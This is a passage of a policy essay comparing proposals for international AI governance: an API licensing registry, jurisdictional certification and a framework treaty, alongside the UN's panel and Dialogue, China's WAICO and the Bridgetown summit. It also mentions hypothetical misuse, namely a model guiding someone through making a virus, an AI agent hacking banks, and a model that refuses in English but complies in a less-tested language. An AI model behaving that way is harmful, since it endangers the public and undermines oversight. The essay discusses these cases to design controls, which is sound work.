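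The EU cannot use its market power to regulate a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in Europe, but the laboratory's own government can regulate it. A new international body would therefore need that government's help or a way to work without it. Bayer, Huang, and Trager and colleagues have each published a design for such a body, and the designs differ mainly in whether they rely on that government.

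### Licensing access to models

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025), a law scholar in Budapest, examined why some international organisations are effective and others are not, and concluded that only those that control a bottleneck can compel cooperation. The International Monetary Fund, for example, controls loans that governments in trouble need. AI has no obvious equivalent. She considers data, talent and computing power too easy to copy, steal or build up independently. She also fears that a strict ban on developing frontier models would drive the work underground, as Prohibition did with alcohol.

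She proposes creating a bottleneck instead. Most businesses use frontier models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model and receive answers. Companies such as OpenAI and Google already set conditions for using their APIs and can cut off customers who violate those conditions. An international body could similarly set conditions for the companies themselves.

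Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* turned this idea into a full design. The EU would begin by inviting governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups to join as members. They would agree on a short charter about transparency, non-malicious use and minimum precautions against failures of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Regions that wanted stricter rules could add them in separate agreements.

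The organisation would then open a registry of APIs that give access to high-risk models. To get a licence, a provider would sign a contract accepting the charter. Licensed APIs would have internet addresses ending in .aiapi so that customers and monitoring software could recognise them. A provider that broke the contract could lose its place in the registry and its access keys, and could be named on a public list of offenders. A rapid-response unit and a Scientific Crisis Board, which could meet within hours, would handle emergencies.

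The mandate covers only catastrophe. Bayer leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because she thinks governments will not agree on them, and her 2025 article advises against even mentioning human rights. This excludes nearly all of the GDPR and most of the AI Act, and the remaining mandate is closest to the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The design therefore relies much more on Europe's reputation as a regulator than on the content of its laws. Bayer argues that the EU can bring rivals together because other governments trust it more than they trust the United States or China, though a government that regards European regulation as a trade barrier may well disagree.

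A narrow mandate probably makes agreement easier, but it does not remove disputes, because members must still decide which risks count as catastrophic. Bayer concedes that even this narrow aim rests on a value judgement and can conflict with corporate profit.

#### ICANN and the WTO as models

The model for the registry is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit that coordinates the internet's address system. ICANN decides which endings, such as .com or .org, go into the master list that computers use to find a website. The companies that run these endings sign contracts with ICANN, and a company that seriously breaks its contract can lose the right to run its ending. The system was set up without a treaty and works well enough that most people never think about it.

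ICANN's weak point is its legitimacy. Trager and colleagues note that critics, especially governments that want more influence, say it lacks legitimate oversight. Most of ICANN's income also comes from fees paid by the domain name industry, which is awkward for a body that enforces contracts with that industry. An AI registry funded by licence fees would have the same problem, and the companies paying those fees would be far richer.

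The analogy also fails on the most important point, which is whether companies have to take part. They have no choice but to use address endings on ICANN's master list, because others don't work for ordinary users, whereas an AI model works just as well at a .com address as at an .aiapi one. Bayer's bottleneck would exist only if governments banned unregistered APIs or the big cloud companies refused to host them. She partly accepts this in her 2025 article, where she calls the bottleneck a legal one and leaves enforcement to member states. But the scheme then depends on state coercion, which the fuller proposal suggests it could do without. On its own, the .aiapi ending would be more like a quality mark, which can still be useful. The operator of .bank, for example, admits only verified banks, so customers can be more cautious about sites without that ending.

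Bayer's other example of a working bottleneck is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which controls access to markets. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case. If the losing government does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to raise tariffs against it or suspend other trade obligations. Because the winner has to impose the penalty itself, the mechanism works best for large economies. In 2007 the WTO allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year in a dispute over online gambling. The sum was trivial to the American economy, and the dispute stayed unresolved for more than a decade. A single member can also easily disable the WTO's appeals body. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the body lost the quorum it needed to hear cases. A losing government could then stall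 a ruling by appealing.

#### Evasion and capture

Bayer lists several ways around an API registry. A company could run an unregistered API, clone a registered one, or use a powerful model only inside its own systems. A group of connected narrow systems might do as much harm as one general system without needing a licence. An AI with no connection could still act through people who follow its advice. But she argues that malicious users mostly depend on public APIs, so controlling these APIs would make attacks considerably harder.

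This is a reasonable defence against casual misuse, but it is much weaker against models that anyone can download, because users can run them on their own computers without the developer's API. Bayer notes that companies increasingly host powerful models instead of distributing them, but the registry might slow that trend. If hosted models need a licence and downloadable ones do not, developers have a new reason to release downloadable models. The organisation would have to cover those releases too, which it cannot do through an API registry.

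The other danger is capture, in which the companies or states that the body is supposed to control may gain control of it. Bayer proposes dividing the body's powers to prevent this. States could veto the founding standards but not individual enforcement decisions. Companies would help to regulate APIs but could not decide alone what counts as a risk. Seats would rotate, members could appeal, and the body would publish its audit results and take public comments on major decisions.

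These safeguards suit slow decisions better than fast ones. A unit that meets within hours cannot hold a public consultation, and its best-informed members will often work for the company under investigation or for a direct competitor. Giving each group of members equal voting power can help. Trager and colleagues cite the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides votes equally among environmental, social and economic members. But equal votes help less when some members depend on the companies to explain what their models can do.

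### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would judge whether each country regulates its own companies properly, an approach called jurisdictional certification. It would supervise companies only if a government asked it to. It would cover only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues consider easier to regulate than military AI.

The process has four steps:

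1. Governments agree on minimum standards. They might require licences for training large models, for the companies that train them and for large data centres.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator to enforce them.
3. The organisation audits the country, looking at both its laws and its ability to enforce them, and decides whether to certify it.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling them advanced chips.

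Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence for models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Heron's model would need one, and its maker would have to tell its regulator in advance what data and hardware it planned to use. A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed AI companies. The regulator would therefore learn of a dangerous project before the model existed, whereas the AI Act mostly exempts development before a model reaches the market.

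The organisation would apply a standard that its members had agreed on, unlike the European Commission when it makes an adequacy decision. An uncertified country could lose access to both customers and chips, a much harsher penalty than the extra paperwork required without an adequacy decision.

#### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Three existing systems work roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. Under Article 38 of its founding treaty, a country that departs from a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. Völkerrechtsblog credits this rule with creating a culture of compliance, because governments can see what their peers are doing.

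ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, however, and publicity alone does not always work. The pressure to improve comes from countries with large markets. In June 2015 ICAO flagged serious weaknesses in Thailand's safety oversight, and in December the American aviation regulator downgraded the country, which kept Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. It also helps countries improve. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

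The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does similar work for shipping. It audits governments, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. Delays are expensive, so shipowners care about the rules even though the IMO can't enforce them itself. The system's weakness is that owners can choose which country's flag to fly, and many register their ships in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands while running their businesses elsewhere. AI companies could likewise settle in the certified country with the most lenient regulator, so the auditors would have to look closely at how each country applies its laws.

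The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 without a treaty, assesses how well countries fight money laundering. Its assessors examine a country's laws, then judge separately whether the country achieves eleven practical results. Countries with serious failings go on a "grey" or "black" list, and banks become wary of doing business there. Governments work hard to get off these lists, but banks often overreact and drop whole groups of customers, including charities and families who receive money from relatives abroad. A similar list for AI could cut off hospitals and universities from AI services in countries whose only failing is a small, underfunded regulator.

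To reduce that risk, Trager and colleagues would let the organisation inspect companies on behalf of governments that can't afford their own experts. Such inspections might also be more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, observed that people would trust a lift less if a sign said the building's owner had inspected it.

#### Would the trade restrictions work?

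Agreements often fail because every government hopes that another will bear the cost of punishing offenders. The design addresses this by requiring countries to put the trade restrictions into their own law before they can be certified. The restrictions would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. The same feature makes the system fragile, because if one of the largest markets left, others might conclude that the restrictions now cost more than they achieved and leave as well.

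Trager and colleagues support trade restrictions by citing a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, with the exception of treaties on trade and finance. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a safety treaty that uses trade restrictions as a punishment is different from a treaty about trade. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a closer precedent. It restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, and nearly every country eventually did.

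AI is harder to stop at a border than refrigerant gas, because customs officers can test a canister but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot while designing a car. Trager and colleagues would bar goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI, and they acknowledge that software is difficult to control. Banning the AI services themselves through cloud companies and payment providers seems much more practical. Export controls on chips seem more practical still, since chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. Any import ban would also have to fit WTO rules, which generally forbid discrimination between members but allow exceptions to protect human life or national security.

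States could try to capture this organisation too. Some might use its audits to learn a rival's technical secrets, as is widely believed to have happened in nuclear inspection. For this reason, national regulators would normally deal with the leading laboratories, and the international auditors would examine the regulators. However, a government could then protect its favourite company by telling its regulator to ignore violations. To detect this, the auditors would need evidence from outside the regulator, such as records of where advanced chips are. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could keep a register of these chips.

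The proposal would start with a small group of willing countries to avoid a long negotiation. Governments would agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Three years later, the Call asked UN members only to explore the idea of an institution.

### A framework treaty with protocols

Huang would give the new body the strongest legal basis, even though building it would take longer. Völkerrechtsblog published the design in July 2026 under the name World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a name it shares with a body founded in Shanghai on China's initiative. Governments would first sign a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general aims and creates the organisation. They would later add detailed duties in separate protocols, each binding only the countries that ratify it.

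Every country would have an equal say in the main assembly, and a council would run the organisation. Standing committees of safety specialists would draft the technical standards. A civil society council would give affected communities, developers and governments an equal voice, though only as advisers. Specialised bodies, each with its own protocol and voting rules, would handle particular tasks. One such body, a Frontier Model Evaluation Facility, would test the most capable models.

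Huang's agenda is far broader than Bayer's. It includes binding standards for high-risk uses, conformity assessment and rules on algorithmic accountability, so it takes more from the AI Act than the other two designs do. It also includes a fund for transferring technology to poorer countries and a shared pool of computing power. The fund and the pool would give countries without leading AI companies a reason to join. But they would be expensive for the countries that have such companies, whose participation matters most for safety.

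#### The nuclear precedent

Huang draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power while checking that nobody diverts material to weapons. Countries declare how much nuclear material they have, and inspectors count it, take environmental samples and compare the results with the declarations. The IAEA's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

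Reporting a violation does not guarantee a response, because any of the Security Council's five permanent members can block one. The IAEA reported North Korea in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of the country's first nuclear test. Another weakness, according to Huang, is that members at different stages of development want different things and the organisation often reaches deadlock.

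The IAEA's history supports the idea of adding powers gradually. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while passing its routine inspections. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and sites in countries that accept it. However, the six years between the discovery and the protocol were a serious delay.

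AI models are also much harder to keep track of than uranium. An inspector can weigh nuclear material, and a country that gives some away has less of it, whereas a company can copy a model onto a hard drive and still have the original. Inspectors could count the chips used for training, but that would do little to help them track copies taken elsewhere.

#### How slow are treaties?

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it came into existence in July 1957. Huang warns that the agency's statute took many years to conclude, but the negotiations were fairly quick by diplomatic standards. Even so, three and a half years would be a long time for AI.

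Framework treaties vary in how quickly they lead to binding rules. Governments adopted a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the much stricter Montreal Protocol only two years later. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which didn't enter into force until 2005. The United States ratified the convention but never the protocol. A government can do the same with any framework treaty, taking credit for joining while avoiding the burdensome duties.

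Only a few companies matter at the frontier of AI, an advantage the ozone negotiators also had. But chemical companies could develop substitutes for the substances that damaged the ozone layer, whereas a government that gives up a more capable AI model has nothing equally good to replace it with. The slow ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention suggests that governments are in no great hurry to join even a treaty that requires little of them.

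The slow pace is a strong argument for starting some of the work without a treaty. ICANN and the FATF both began that way, and a group of regulators could agree on common tests while diplomats negotiate. It is a weaker argument against negotiating a treaty at all, because an informal group cannot bind a government that changes its mind.

### What happens when a model fails a test

Suppose states have agreed on a test for whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Heron's maker releases a new model, and a week later independent evaluators find that it fails the test. So far the model is available only through the company's website and API. The company's home country has joined whichever system applies.

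Under Bayer's design, the rapid-response unit and the Scientific Crisis Board meet within hours, examine the evidence and conclude that the maker has broken its contract. The organisation then removes Heron's API from the registry and revokes the keys. The maker can appeal, but no government can veto the decision. Everyone who uses Heron loses the service, including the Spanish bank that assesses loans with it, so the unit will probably face pressure to wait. This is by far the fastest of the possible responses if cloud companies and governments respect the decision, but if they ignore it, Heron keeps running at its old address.

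Under the design by Trager and colleagues, Heron's home regulator acts first. It can order the company to withdraw the model and suspend its licence, and if it does so promptly, no other country needs to act. If the regulator does nothing, perhaps because Heron is the country's most successful export, the International AI Organization reviews the country's certificate. The Thai aviation case took about six months from ICAO's warning to the American downgrade, and an AI case could easily take as long. If the country loses its certificate, other members stop buying its AI products and selling it chips. That also hurts AI companies that have done nothing wrong, which gives them a reason to lobby their government to deal with Heron. The threat would work well against a medium-sized economy but would be far less convincing against the United States, which opposes a central body and whose companies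 design most of the best chips.

Huang's organisation can do only what its protocols allow. If the home country has ratified just the framework convention, other members can raise the matter and ask for an explanation. If it has also ratified a protocol on safety testing, the Frontier Model Evaluation Facility can repeat the test and the organisation can find the country in breach. The essay proposes compliance monitoring and dispute settlement but specifies no penalty. Governments would have to write one into the protocol, and negotiations would be most likely to stall over it.

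A board with the powers of the European Data Protection Board could outvote Heron's home regulator and bind it to the result. Under the GDPR's deadlines, this takes about three months from the regulator's draft decision, or four and a half in a complex case, but the regulator can take years to prepare the draft.

The GDPR also has an emergency procedure, which would suit this case better. Under Article 66, a national authority can impose temporary measures for up to three months and ask the board for an urgent binding decision, which is due within two weeks. In July 2023 Norway's authority used these powers to restrict Meta's advertising based on tracking people's behaviour. That October the board told the Irish authority to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. A similar procedure for AI would let one country block Heron at home immediately and then ask the others to follow.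 None of the three designs lets other countries overrule a home regulator so directly. But a world board would have no court like the EU's, so it would depend on a treaty to make its votes binding, and a government that lost a vote could still leave.

If Heron's maker has also published the model for download, an international body could still punish the company or its home country and ask websites to remove the files, but it could not recall the copies already made. Downloadable models therefore have to be tested before release. The Call asks for this, and the licensing system that Trager and colleagues propose could enforce it if the home regulator does its job.

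## The case for working through the United Nations, and what exists there

Most designs for a new AI institution start with a small group of willing states. The UN already has 193 members, including many that have never taken part in an AI summit, and its supporters think it should make the rules for a technology used everywhere.

The wider UN family includes models for AI governance, such as the aviation agency ICAO and the nuclear inspectorate IAEA, which audit governments or inspect sites. The UN has built much less for AI. It has a scientific panel that writes reports and a forum where governments, companies and others discuss them, but neither can make or enforce rules.

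If Heron failed its virus test, the panel could describe the result in its next report, and the forum could discuss it at its next meeting, in May 2027. But neither could demand documents from Heron's maker, and no government would have to act on the report or the discussion.

### How the UN came to have a panel and a forum

The UN's early work on AI consisted mostly of principles. In 2021 UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and it later published a method for assessing a system's ethical impact. Also in 2021, the UN's human rights office urged governments to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and to suspend the sale of those that put rights at high risk. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits these texts with laying the foundation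 for AI governance based on human rights. The EU later wrote its own list of bans into the AI Act and backed them with fines, which the human rights office has no power to do.

In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The weakness of the present bodies is partly deliberate, because the advisory body considered a full international AI agency and did not recommend one at that stage. It thought states might later need an institution that could monitor and enforce rules.

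Governments took up both recommendations in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly carried them out in resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All member states endorsed the resolution, according to *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance*, a UN News report republished by Global Issues. The process, from the advisory body to the Dialogue's first meeting, took less than three years.

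### Mandates, money and a lopsided vote

The UN Panel has 40 members from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 and publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

The Global Dialogue receives these reports. It meets for two days a year alongside an existing summit so that governments and others can exchange good practice, make their rules more compatible and share information about serious AI incidents. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format", meaning that it does not draft treaties. It also has no power to obtain information, and a company that loses control of a model has no duty to tell the Dialogue.

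The General Assembly gave the Dialogue no new money from the UN's regular budget. According to Camelli and de Mooij, the Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions and on help from existing UN organisations. The UN Panel also has support from the UN system. Voluntary funding is awkward for a forum that is supposed to represent everyone, because only some governments can afford to contribute and they may expect a say over the agenda. The UN's finances are also poor after large funding cuts by the Trump administration.

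The unanimity of August 2025 did not last into February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. About 70 countries did not vote, so the result is better evidence of the United States' isolation than of how much other countries cared about the panel.

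The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel, whose 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates.

UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN's own budget, so they don't bind outvoted members the way EU decisions can. The Assembly outvoted the United States to create its panel, but the American government can ignore everything the panel writes. In the EU's Meta case, the Irish authority had to carry out a decision it had opposed.

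### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing from the Brookings Institution, call it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. It had four themes:

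- the opportunities and implications of AI
- the gap between countries that have AI capacity and those that don't
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight.

Groups disagreed about priorities during the preparations, for which the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and supervise AI. Most other groups put safety first.

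This is partly a difference of interests. A health minister whose country has no large data centre and few AI engineers has more immediate worries than an AI system escaping from a laboratory in California. But a country also needs some AI capacity before it can do anything about safety. Heron may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply in a language its maker barely tested, and the country where people speak that language needs someone who can check for this.

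The UN Panel presented its first report in Geneva, and Guterres announced several initiatives, including a child safety pledge, a capacity-building network and a global fund for AI. He also wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The EU's representative argued for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The formal output was a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

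At a closed discussion at Brookings later that month, several participants viewed the meeting positively on balance, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the meeting's discussion abstract and the way forward unclear.

The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue has a mandate for only this one further meeting, while the UN Panel has a term of three years. Unless the General Assembly renews the Dialogue, the panel will keep writing annual reports for a forum that no longer meets. The review of the Compact would be an obvious occasion to decide on renewal, and perhaps to give the Dialogue a proper budget.

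### Why supporters want every state at the table

The best-known figure in favour of the UN comes from the advisory body's 2024 report, which found that 118 countries took part in none of seven significant AI governance initiatives outside the UN. These included work by the G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Only seven countries, all from the developed world, took part in all of the initiatives. Most of the world's states therefore had no say in these rules, even though their citizens use the same models.

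Guterres gave a similar figure in November 2026, when he said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He was presumably not counting discussions within the UN, since the General Assembly had held a meeting on AI governance for all its members the previous September.

Camelli and de Mooij make the fullest case for working through the UN. They concede that the G7 and the OECD can move faster on technical standards, but argue that rules made by such groups will reflect the power of a few states and companies. They say only the UN can bring together the governments that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the communities it affects. They cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, showing that American and Chinese companies run more than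 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no such centres. A government in one of those countries can't do much on its own if a foreign company changes its prices, withdraws its model or releases a dangerous one.

Norway, one of the two governments behind the Call, paid for this work, though that does not make the argument wrong. As a small country, Norway would benefit from rules that bind larger ones, as would most UN members.

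A second argument is that governance works better when it includes every country. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, points out that frontier models are built in only a couple of places but their risks can spread anywhere. He cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. An AI agent that can break into banks will find the easiest targets in countries that don't belong to any club, and money stolen there can pass through the same international payment system as everyone else's. This argument is too closely tied to cyberattacks to justify universal membership by itself, but it gives rich countries a selfish reason to want every country included.

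 The same weakness matters for other dangers too, because a country that cannot test a model cannot warn its neighbours about it.

### What governments outside the West asked for

During the General Assembly's opening week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside the Western AI powers and China. These governments wanted quite different things.

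Türkiye went furthest, with President Erdoğan saying that a common legal framework was long overdue and asking for a UN convention on AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules, because AI will affect them all. South Africa made the same demand for Africa and, like the Democratic Republic of Congo, linked AI to its mineral resources. Congo's prime minister mentioned cobalt in particular. Such resources may give countries with no AI laboratories some bargaining power.

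Other governments worried more about missing out on AI. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Nigeria's vice president, delivering his president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India defended each nation's right to develop its own models, and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed any regulation in advance.

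At a Security Council meeting on AI, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If states froze development at today's level, the companies with the best models would keep their lead, and latecomers might never catch up. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose could have this effect on a poor country whose regulator failed the audit.

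Dar's warning is the most important of these statements for anyone designing an institution. Poorer states have little reason to accept limits on AI unless they also get access to it, and the UN is the forum where they are numerous enough to insist on both. But the statements also weaken the idea that universal membership would produce strong rules, because a text acceptable to Türkiye, India and Argentina would probably contain very little about what a laboratory may build.

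### A roadmap or a convention

Camelli and de Mooij want to combine safety and access in a single "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a framework with six annexes that governments could negotiate. The first annex would create a common method for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. Others would cover reliable information and elections, access to computing power and data, and governments' use of AI. The last would compare ways of organising the UN's work on AI, such as a council or an observatory.

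The fifth annex comes closest to European law. It would set minimum requirements for documentation and disclosure, and provide templates for countries to recognise each other's rules. Heron's maker might then prepare one set of technical documents for regulators in Brussels, Nairobi and Brasília. This mutual recognition resembles the GDPR's adequacy decisions, except that the EU would no longer set the standard and judge compliance alone.

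The Dialogue is supposed to produce the Roadmap over its first two sessions, but it does not negotiate. Its co-chairs can record that many governments favour a common testing framework, but for governments to agree on one, the General Assembly would have to start a separate negotiation. The first session produced no mandate for such a negotiation, and the second lasts two days.

A convention of the kind Erdoğan wants could bind the states that ratify it, but the UN's most recent digital treaty suggests that it would take years. In December 2019 the General Assembly decided to draft a convention against cybercrime, and it adopted the text in December 2024. The convention then needed 40 ratifications to take effect. Governments could draw on decades of national law on computer crime and a European treaty when drafting it, whereas they still disagree about what an AI treaty should regulate.

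### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened in Geneva, 29 countries signed an agreement to create it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

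WAICO is not part of the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) presents it as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. He apparently preferred having some influence over it to treating it as a rival.

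Twelve of the first signatories were Asian and ten were African (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The others included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania (Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). That brought the total to 37. By November it was 38, according to China's foreign ministry (Chinese business outlet 第一财经, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

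Countries that sign the agreement must still approve it. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, before any other country had ratified it. Russia's government accepted it in a decision published on 18 November, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Chinese officials said in early November that they were still working to get the organisation running.

WAICO has broad declared aims, but in practice it focuses on helping developing countries use AI. Xi promised them 5,000 training places over five years. If all 37 other members shared these equally, each would get about 27 a year, which would help a small ministry but will not create an AI industry. WAICO's announced programme includes nothing like the inspections or licences in the Western designs.

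Participants in the Brookings discussion dismissed WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. The claim about African members is hard to reconcile with the list of original signatories, about a third of which were African. The criticism about optics is stronger, since China has so far probably done more for AI capacity abroad by releasing models that anyone can download than through its diplomacy.

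Governments can join more than one camp. Kazakhstan's president signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call, and his country is a founding member of WAICO. In June it also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission supported the Call. Neither the Call nor WAICO includes even a quarter of the UN's members, which helps the argument for working through the UN. However, all members attend the UN's own forum because participation commits them to almost nothing.

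### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to the Xinhua report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The organisers did not plan for a negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda.

Guterres asked member states for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants it within a year, with credible and independent oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise carry them out. He also wants countries to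 learn from one another's serious incidents and near misses.

Three days earlier, Gill had described the proposal more modestly, saying "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use the framework to build their own safety institutions. Making it voluntary makes the one-year deadline more realistic, because governments can approve it without parliamentary ratification. But the proposal doesn't explain how the independent oversight would work. Someone would have to pay the evaluators and persuade companies to give them access, which companies would have no obligation to do. The framework's most likely use is as a template for countries without an AI law, which could copy its tests and transparency rules into their own legislation, much as others have borrowed from the GDPR.

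Mottley raised the problem of enforcement. She agreed that a laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 inhabitants, so a company that disliked the condition could stop selling there. If a hundred countries put the same clause in their contracts, refusing would cost the company much more. Small states could together build the kind of market power the EU has alone, and a UN framework could supply the common wording.

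President Macron suggested something similar in a video message, saying that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call.

The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors so that every country would have basic computing power. As in Geneva, the requests for capacity were more concrete than those for safety.

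### A change of leadership at the UN

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, five weeks after asking for the framework, and the UN has not chosen his successor. The Security Council must recommend a candidate to the General Assembly. A recommendation needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom or France. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that a tenth informal ballot failed on 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, had 11 supporters, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight supporters, and one permanent member opposed her. If the Council does not agree in time, one of Guterres's deputies might run the UN as a caretaker.

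Hickok and colleagues argue that the choice of the next secretary-general will be critical for AI governance, because whoever is chosen will have to build on the UN Panel's report and on the initiatives that Guterres announced in Geneva. They have an interest in the outcome, since their organisation proposed an international AI panel to the advisory body in 2023. Still, much of the UN's work on AI began with Guterres, who convened the advisory body, proposed the fund and asked for the framework. A successor who needed American support to win the job might be slower to press for any of these. Even a successor who takes office on 1 January will have less than eleven months to meet Guterres's deadline.

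## The case for shared scientific assessment across disciplines

Türkiye wants an AI convention, while Argentina's president opposes regulating AI in advance at all. They disagree partly about values, which no report will settle, and partly about facts, such as whether current models can help a criminal shut down a power station and how much better the next ones will be. Supporters of shared scientific assessment think states should settle the facts first, because a government that doubts a danger will not accept limits meant to prevent it.

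When the UN Panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, Guterres said he was looking to it for "an authoritative reference point", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). At the press conference, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the panel's two co-chairs, explained that the panel makes no recommendations in order to keep truth separate from preferences, because "when they mix, the truth gets distorted".

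Supporters add that computer scientists can measure what a model does in a test, but cannot by themselves assess the harm it does in the world, which also depends on budgets, courts and the habits of the people who use it.

### One cyberattack seen by four disciplines
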